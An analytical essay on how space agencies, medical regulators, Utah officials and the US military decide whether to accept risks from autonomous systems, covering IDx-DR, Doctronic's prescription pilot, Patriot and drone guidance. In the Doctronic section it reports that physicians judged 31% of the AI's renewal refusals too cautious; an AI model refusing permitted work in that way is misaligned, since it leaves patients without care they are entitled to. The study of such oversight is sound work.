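Managers' most basic objection to autonomous software is that they cannot predict what it will do. People can read and simulate a fixed list of commands before sending it, but software that chooses its own actions may face more situations than anyone can test. The fault in Remote Agent supports this objection.

Engineers can reply that predictable commands can still have unpredictable results. In 2024, Perseverance's planners expected a hill called Summerland Trail to be simple because it looked like ground rovers had crossed before, but the wheels got so little grip that many drives stopped early. In 2009, the Spirit rover became permanently stuck in sand on a route that people had planned. This reply is persuasive when onboard software has better information than the planners, as it does about rocks just ahead, but weaker for sand, which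 Perseverance's software does not recognize.

Managers also point out that they cannot replace a spacecraft on Mars. Maimone and colleagues report that the Perseverance team has sent the rover a small software fix about every 30 months, compared with every nine months in Curiosity's first ten years. They attribute part of the difference to greater caution, because NASA required Perseverance to keep working until a future lander could collect its samples. Driving a few hundred meters farther each day may not justify even a small risk to samples that took years to gather.

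The engineers answer that keeping the old software also sets a mission back, as it did in 2024 with two months without autonomous driving. NASA's definition of risk supports them, since under it a mission that collects less than planned has also fallen short. But a manager who approves a fatal update will have to explain the loss of the rover, while hardly anyone will ask about samples that an overcautious team never reached. Recording the expected loss from each refused update would make it easier to compare wrongly refusing an update with wrongly approving one.

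A third reason agencies refuse onboard autonomy is that new software often arrives late and can delay a launch. Engineers have had the most success with this objection when they proposed smaller changes. The Mars 2020 landing team added navigation to a system that already worked, and the Remote Agent team accepted an experiment that controllers could end. Such compromises are harder when the mission is impossible without the new software. A manager then has to compare the autonomous mission with a different one, as NASA did when it asked whether the sites that were safe without terrain navigation were good enough.

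## How regulators and hospitals approve autonomous medical systems

A manufacturer can test a medical device on hundreds of patients before anyone approves it, but a space agency cannot make hundreds of trial landings on Mars. More organizations also share the decision. The manufacturer judges the device's risks, a regulator decides whether to allow its sale, and each hospital or clinic decides whether to use it.

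### Weighing benefit against residual risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may authorize a device only with reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Its regulations treat a device as safe when the probable health benefits of its intended use outweigh the probable risks. Reviewers consider how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, and how severe and likely the harms are. For diagnostic software, most of the harm comes from wrong answers. Reviewers also consider the alternatives, the uncertainty of the evidence and patients' views of the trade-off. The FDA has no fixed formula for combining these factors, so it makes a judgment and states its reasons.

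Manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They set criteria for acceptable risk, list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. They then reduce the risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protective measures and finally by warning users.

Next, the company compares each residual risk with its criteria for acceptable risk, which the standard lets it set. If a risk is still too high and the company cannot practicably reduce it further, it may proceed only if evidence shows that the benefits of the intended use outweigh that risk. Otherwise it has to change the device or narrow its use. The company also judges all the residual risks together, because risks that are tolerable individually can be too high in combination.

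Autonomous software needs stronger evidence than supervised software because its manufacturer cannot count a clinician's review of the output as a safeguard.

### The trial of IDx-DR

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the images. The disease damages the retina's blood vessels and can cause blindness. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs each eye twice. The software then reports that the patient has more than mild retinopathy, that the patient does not, or that the images are too poor to judge.

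The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a trial at ten primary care sites that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, which three expert readers graded without seeing the software's answers. The analysis covered the 819 participants with usable results from both the software and the expert readers.

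| Experts' finding | Software detected disease | Software did not detect disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| No such disease (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4% against a required 85%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people who did not have the disease, a specificity of 89.5% against a required 82.5%.

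The sensitivity result was less certain than the specificity result. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. The interval for specificity, 86.9% to 93.1%, was entirely above the specificity threshold.

Missing results could also have hidden failures, because the experts had no completed reading for 35 participants. If all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That assumption is extreme, since only about 24% of the analyzed participants had the disease, but it shows how much the missing participants could have changed the result.

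The software could not analyze the images of another 38 participants, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower sensitivity to 83.2%. But under the instructions, clinics must retest or refer anyone who gets no result, so these patients should still reach a specialist.

### Why the FDA tolerated missed cases

Of the 581 people whom the software cleared, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. The FDA judged this tolerable because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find it. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist for other conditions, and the specialist would find some of the missed cases. A false alarm would lead to an examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

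In the trial, the software also detected every participant whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade. But it missed some patients with swelling in or near the center of the retina, whom a delay could harm more: one of 29 with significant swelling in photographs, and three of 19 with central swelling on a more detailed scan.

Repeat screening is also a limited safeguard, because the software will probably miss the same eye again until the disease changes. In a separate study, operators put 24 participants through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 of them got the same answer every time. If misses were random, a second test would reduce the share of cases missed from 12.6% to 1.6%, but this consistency suggests they are not.

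The annual eye examination can correct IDx-DR's mistakes only in patients who attend it, and they need the software less than patients who skip it.

The FDA imposed special controls, which also apply to later devices of the same type. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, a manufacturer must analyze the hazards, test the software under realistic conditions and report how results vary with the operator and the camera. It must also provide training and show that the training works. Labels must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up is critical.

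The authorization also limits IDx-DR to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. A protocol defines which software changes are large enough to need another FDA submission, so the company cannot rely indefinitely on evidence from an older version.

### Patients who would otherwise go unscreened

The main benefit the FDA cited was potentially wider access to screening, but it did not estimate how many patients would otherwise go unscreened. The size of the benefit depends heavily on that number. The table below is for 100 people with retinopathy and assumes that a specialist would find every case.

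| Share who would see a specialist anyway | Cases found without the software | Cases found if the software replaces that visit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 22 | 87 | 65 more |
| 50% | 50 | 87 | 37 more |
| 87% | 87 | 87 | None |
| 100% | 100 | 87 | 13 fewer |

Detection helps only if the patient then gets care. If 64% of the patients whom the software flags see a specialist, only 56 of the 87 benefit. In that case, the software is better than relying on specialist visits alone only if fewer than 56% of patients would have seen a specialist without it.

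In the ACCESS trial, published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes either to autonomous screening at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the screening group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. The software found signs of eye disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist.

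The 100% figure is partly due to the trial's design, because patients were screened during a visit they were already making. But clinics would use the software the same way, so the gain in access is real. The trial did not show that the software saved anyone's sight, and most participants were younger than the adults the FDA's authorization covers.

Trials elsewhere also found practical benefits. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who received an immediate AI result and referral went to the follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited days for a human reading. In Bangladesh, eye specialists completed about 40% more patient visits per hour when AI screened patients first. These trials also did not measure the effect on eyesight.

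### What a hospital must still decide

FDA authorization permits a hospital to use a device but does not show that the device will work well there. The hospital must first decide which patients will use it. If it offers autonomous screening only to people overdue for an eye examination, it gets most of the gain shown in the table without replacing examinations that would have found more.

The hospital then needs to validate the system locally by testing it with its own patients, staff and equipment. Retinopathy was unusually common in the IDx-DR trial, partly because the company sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. If 10% of a hospital's patients had retinopathy, the software would correctly flag about 87 of every 1,000 people screened and wrongly flag about 94. Fewer than half of those flagged would have the disease, compared with 73% in the trial, and the hospital would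 need about 180 specialist appointments to see them all.

Sensitivity takes longer to check because the hospital would need about 175 patients with the disease to estimate it within five percentage points, and would have to screen about 1,750 people to find them. The hospital would notice problems with the photographs much sooner. In the trial, operators got all the photographs at the first attempt for only 65% of participants, and nearly a quarter of participants needed drops to widen their pupils. A clinic that could not give the drops would often get no result.

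A hospital can check both by running the software silently, as long as specialists examine the same patients and staff act only on the specialists' findings. The hospital should arrange a second look whenever the software flags disease that the specialist did not see. Hospitals have good reason to run these checks, since a widely used sepsis model did much worse in independent tests than its developer had reported.

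The hospital must also decide who is responsible for errors. According to IDx-DR's label, physicians should review its results and advise patients on referrals, but a primary care doctor usually can't tell whether the software read a retina correctly. It seems reasonable to hold the manufacturer responsible for the reading, and the clinic for the photographs and the referral. The contract should state this before the clinic screens its first patient, and name the person who can suspend the system.

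Finally, the hospital needs to decide in advance when to stop using the software. Suppose specialists re-examine 300 cleared patients every quarter. If the software performs as it did in the trial and 10% of patients have the disease, they should find about five missed cases. A hospital that pauses the software at ten or more would have a 2% chance of a false alarm each quarter. But if sensitivity fell to 75%, the hospital would have about a 40% chance of pausing in any one quarter. It should therefore watch for signs that appear sooner, such as a jump in unusable images or an unannounced software update.

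### Where FDA review is uncertain

Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation in 2016, if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026, but software that acts without a clinician still does not qualify. The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to its AI, which lets the manufacturer update the AI within agreed bounds without a new submission.

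Generative AI has no separate route to approval, so the FDA judges it by intended use and risk, as it does other software. Generative systems are harder to evaluate than IDx-DR, which has only three possible outputs. A system that converses with patients can ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer or give bad advice in many ways, and a single sensitivity figure cannot measure all of these errors.

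It is also unclear which systems the FDA will choose to review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah had waived the requirements and the FDA had signaled no plan to intervene. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that a state can waive only its own law and asked whether such a system is a medical device that needs FDA review before use.

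The FDA's decision to stay out is not a finding that the benefits outweigh the risks. In practice, it left that judgment to Utah.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the company's pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension.

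Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other medicines. It refers doubtful cases to a physician.

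The agreement provides for staged authorization:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but it does not set the level of agreement needed to advance. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised only that the AI must show "consistent safety" first. The IDx-DR trial, by contrast, had numerical pass-fail thresholds.

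The first stage is also too small to reveal rare dangers. Even if none of 250 patients had a serious error, the rule of three would rule out only error rates above 1.2%. Monthly sampling could miss rare errors too. If ten renewals in a month were dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

### How Utah weighed the risk

Critics wanted the AI to consult each patient's full medical record, which might show a recent blood test or hospital stay that a prescription database omits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared three options for the state: require access to the record or a free video appointment, encourage patients to accept one of them, or change nothing.

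The office chose encouragement over a strict requirement, with a record of why patients decline. It used existing prescription renewal practices as its baseline. Covering doctors often approve requests with little individual review, telehealth doctors often lack earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. A strict requirement would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

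This comparison uses a realistic baseline fairly, but the office conceded that it is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a full record is most useful in long-term illness. The office also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The list was evidently less safe than the office had assumed when it argued for encouragement.

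The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are linked to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure covers the whole problem, so it doesn't measure the pilot's benefit. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and his examples included patients who can't afford their medicine. Faster renewal doesn't lower the drug's price, and it prevents harm only when the patient would otherwise have gone without the drug.

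Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for the pilot. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Stanford's Michelle Mello noted in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable for an AI's errors.

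### Results and objections

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses against deliberate misuse, though the office thought the safeguards protected typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Some benefits, such as faster renewals, are unlikely to appear while a physician must approve each renewal. But this schedule means Utah could reduce physician review before knowing whether the benefit is large enough to justify the added risk.

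Fierce Healthcare reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious. The pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after it began.

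State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, so some of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. However, the 97% figure is biased upwards. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the score but could not lower it by catching renewals the first had wrongly approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

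The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe, partly because physicians may trust its recommendations too much. The physicians who classified heart sounds less accurately after seeing AI advice give this concern some support. Doctronic could test for excessive trust by having physicians decide a sample of requests before they see the AI's answer.

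Other physicians objected to the decision itself. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the system to be suspended immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

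The state's reply justifies continuing the first stage but not moving to the second. At the Utah Medical Board's June meeting, one member said the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). A representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and does not cover autonomous use. Utah has since set up a joint working group with the board.

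Mello also warned that approval of one narrow use can quickly lead to much broader ones. In September 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's app issues first prescriptions for acne creams, a step that Doctronic's agreement prohibits. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that physicians will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The app will then prescribe alone for 500 more, and a physician will check its decisions daily. Even a perfect record on 100 patients would rule out only error rates above about 3%. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, since the app cannot prescribe pills or treat severe cases, but it would be far too little for a blood thinner.

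## How militaries accept the risk of autonomous systems

Autonomous weapons, unlike diagnostic devices, face enemies who have every reason to deceive them. A weapon's mistakes can also kill friendly soldiers or civilians. The US military uses two sets of rules to decide whether to accept the risk. A system-safety standard covers accidents with any equipment, from trucks to missiles, and a directive covers autonomy in weapons.

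### Who signs for a hazard

The Department of Defense's system safety standard is *MIL-STD-882E*, from 2012. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a version amended in September 2023 as current. Engineers must assess hazards from autonomy and AI, including those of autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

Engineers first rate the severity of a possible accident as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, and a critical one could leave someone partly disabled for life. They then rate its probability as frequent, probable, occasional, remote or improbable, and a risk matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. A critical hazard is a high risk if it is frequent or probable, a serious risk if it is occasional, and a medium risk if it is remote or improbable. A catastrophic hazard is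 always at least a medium risk unless the designers eliminate it.

The matrix has the usual flaws of risk matrices, including wide categories. In the standard's example figures, "remote" runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, so two hazards with that rating can differ a thousandfold in probability.

Designers then reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort through warnings and training. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) sets out who may accept the remaining risk. The program manager accepts low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees several programs, and a high risk goes to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole service such as the Army. Before either executive can accept a risk, a representative of the troops who will use the equipment must formally agree, and the executive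 can still refuse.

The authority must sign to accept the risk before the equipment exposes anyone to the hazard, even in a test. Gill explains that 882E dropped the term "residual risk" because of this rule. A prototype without its final brakes is more dangerous than the finished vehicle will be, so the authority has to accept the risk present on the day of the test. The signature is valid only for one configuration and one set of operating conditions.

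When a new hazard appears after equipment is in service, the military can ground the fleet or accept the higher risk while it makes repairs. Gill writes that grounding is generally unacceptable to the troops because they need the equipment for their missions. In that case, Gill says, they should insist on immediate warnings to operators and a deadline for the repair. Without the deadline, temporary acceptance of the risk could easily become permanent.

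### One hazard, four degrees of control

Software's probability of failure is hard to estimate, for the reasons Butler and Finelli described. According to slides from NDIA, the US defense industry's association, analysts often assume that the software will fail. The standard therefore rates software by how severe an accident it could cause and how much control it has. Together these ratings give a criticality index, which determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software.

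Suppose a slow robotic truck in a supply depot could crush a worker's foot. The hazard is critical because the injury could be permanent. The table uses the grid that NDIA reproduces.

| Degree of control | What the truck's software does | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | Gives a human driver information about people nearby | 4 | Safety testing |
| Redundant | Issues commands that a driver must complete, with independent backups | 3 | In-depth safety testing, plus analysis of the requirements and architecture |
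| Semi-autonomous | Drives, but an independent sensor has time to brake | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
| Autonomous | Drives, and nothing can reliably detect an error and stop the truck in time | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |

The hazard is the same in every row, but the engineers have more work to do when the software has more control. If the truck were fast enough to kill someone, the indexes would be 3, 2, 1 and 1. The independent brake would still make the truck safer, but it would no longer reduce the engineers' work.

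According to NDIA, if the examination of a hazard is incomplete, the hazard still gets a risk level based on its index, which is high for index 1 and serious for index 2. The manager of the autonomous truck must therefore either pay for the analysis or ask the service's acquisition executive to accept a high risk without it. The rule is sensible because it makes missing evidence as visible as a known danger.

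The standard has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Its strictest requirement, code analysis, is the least informative one for a trained model. Managers also have a reason to claim that a person could intervene, since that can lower the index. The standard's definition of semi-autonomous software limits such claims because it requires that someone could detect the error and act in time, so software does not qualify if its supervisor has only half a second to respond.

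### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

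Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting them into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

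- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, with the same restriction on targets.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

At the first review, the officials must verify that the design leaves commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. The design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures,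 and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use.

The directive sets no numerical limit on failures. It requires the military to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging a target. NASA's handbook rejects minimizing risk as a goal for much the same reason. But NASA's managers must at least state the total risk they accept, while the directive lets the officials judge what is acceptable. The directive assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

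An approval lapses if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. This is stricter than letting a vendor replace an AI agent's underlying model without new tests, as some companies do.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the two approvals and the list of things to verify. The directive's separate requirements for testing and human judgment still apply, but senior officials no longer check through the review that the weapon meets them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and no test for urgency. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI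 Provisions*, the notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long the waiver should last.

Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. Before the 2023 revision, defense-policy scholar Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

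The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Human judgment can mean a commander's decision about where, when and why to use the weapon, without anyone approving each shot. Even officials describe the policy loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", a phrase the Congressional Research Service uses only for semi-autonomous weapons.

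### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 30 that the military would create a command to speed the adoption of autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that the command should begin operating by October 2027. Neither report mentions new rules for reviewing weapons. The Pentagon must tell the defense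 committees of Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so lawmakers may learn of a revision before the public does. Until a revision is published, the 2023 text is the best public guide.

CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons to cover the whole chain of software that finds and attacks a target, because the drone at the end of the chain may be its least important part. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors a more modest update. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change."

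*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would go further by writing the existing review into law. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene and a record of how targets were selected, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The database may be the most valuable of these requirements because the military could use it to estimate failure rates from experience. But the bill would rely on one office for testing standards, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

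### Collision avoidance and the Patriot

Two older systems show why military decisions about autonomy can turn out well or badly. In the F-16 fighter, automatic ground-collision avoidance compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time to react, the software rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Pilots usually get into this position because they have lost consciousness or become disoriented. According to US Air Force figures, flying into the ground had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

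The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because a pilot is no worse off if the software misses a collision than if it were not installed. Software that takes the controls when nothing is wrong adds a new danger, and pilots who lose trust in it will switch it off. The software therefore waits until the last moment to act, and the developers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes.

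The Air Force introduced the system in 2014. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, had credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and the total has probably risen since. These figures are unusually convincing because an aircraft that close to the ground with an unresponsive pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery after the plane's instruments showed that the battery's radar had locked on to it.

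The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its findings in 2005. It judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, but found three failings:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly.
- Batteries often had little information about what else was in the air, because the links between them and other units were inadequate.
- Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

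The board recommended giving operators more control, though it recognized that heavy automation suited the massed missile attacks the Army had prepared for. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If it had misidentified just one friendly flight in 1,000 as a threat, it would have produced about 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones. It shot down two friendly aircraft, which is a low rate per sortie (about one in 20,000) but a high one relative to the nine missiles it engaged.

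Human approval did not reliably prevent such errors either. A British inquiry found that the battery had classified the Tornado it destroyed as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. With no other information, the crew could do little more than accept or reject the classification.

The F-16 system has an easier task than Patriot because it only needs to know where its own aircraft and the ground are. Its mistakes also mainly endanger the pilot it protects, while Patriot's harmed people in other aircraft. Yet a supervised battery that defends troops against sudden missile attack would probably be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09. Senior review would not slow the battery's response to incoming missiles, because it would take place years before the attack.

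### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best-known recent figures for a benefit of military autonomy come from Ukraine's small attack drones. A pilot normally steers the drone by video all the way to the target, so it often misses if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the link is lost.

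In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that year that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, so the success rate without autonomous guidance may be closer to 30%.

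The gain may be smaller than reported, because the figures do not come from a controlled trial and people who build or use the guidance have an interest in its reputation. Crews may also save the guided drones for clear targets, and better crews may get them first. A hit does not always destroy the target, and the guidance may stop working when the enemy changes its camouflage.

The purchase can still be worthwhile if the gain is much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100.

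| Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Cost per hit without | Cost per hit with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | $3,333 | $800 |
| 30% | 75% | $1,667 | $800 |
| 30% | 36% | $1,667 | $1,667 |

At these prices, guidance pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a fifth.

The figures do not show how often guided drones hit the wrong thing. An unguided drone that loses its link usually crashes, which wastes the drone but often does no harm. A guided drone continues, and if its software has locked on to a civilian van, the pilot may no longer be able to stop it. Ukraine does not follow the American directive, but under it this drone would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, because the pilot selects the target. A drone that looked for a new target after losing its first one would need that review, even if most of its software were the same.

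### Speed against imperfect alignment

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that replaced such comparisons with a general rule. It stated that the military must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

The memo's main reason was that military AI is a race, and the side that adopts and improves the technology fastest will win. It therefore treated slow testing, certification and contracting as obstacles to remove, and called for the newest commercial models to be available to the military within 30 days of their public release. Officials have repeated the argument since. In September, Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that maximizes "the ability to adapt". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten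 U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force rejecting "slow-moving bureaucracy".

Delaying a system can lead to deaths. Engineers had flown a working version of the F-16's collision avoidance system in 1998, sixteen years before the Air Force introduced it, and pilots died in the meantime in crashes it might have prevented. But no single rule can determine how much testing is worth waiting for. Suppose a defensive system would save ten soldiers a month, and a thorough test would take three months. Thirty soldiers would die during the delay whom the system would have saved. If there is a 20% chance of a flaw that would kill 100 people before anyone corrected it, a test that was sure to find the flaw would save 20 lives on average, and the military should not wait. If the chance is 40%, the test would save 40 lives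 on average, and the military should wait. The memo gave no such estimates for the risk of delay or the risk of a flaw.

The consequences of a failure also matter. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 to object to a hurried revision of the directive. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might then withdraw the right to use its bases or airspace. In the example above, a flaw that also led to the loss of a base could justify the test at much less than a 40% chance.

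Gallego argued that this gives enemies a reason to cause such accidents deliberately, by manipulating systems that the US has fielded hastily. He asked how the Pentagon would weigh rapid adoption against this danger, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was responsible for preventing harm to civilians. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 also reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements.

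A supporter of the memo can reply that an enemy will exploit slowness too, and that soldiers without a working defense against drones are already dying. This is a strong argument for fielding defensive systems early, within narrow operating limits, while tests continue. It gives less support for dropping the tests, because Hegseth says he wants quick correction, and a military cannot correct its weapons quickly if it does not know how they fail.

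### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also led to a dispute about who is entitled to accept the risk. As Liang recounts, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon retaliated with measures that Liang calls unprecedented, including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

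Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without human oversight. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, answered that the military could come to depend on a model and then find in an emergency that the vendor would not let the military use it. Michael is also one of the officials who must approve autonomous weapons before development begins.

Michael has a good case that a private company should not decide how a democracy defends itself. A vendor is unelected, and it cannot judge the consequences of refusing a use because it does not know the military's alternatives. A commander who plans around a tool also needs to know in advance that it will be available.

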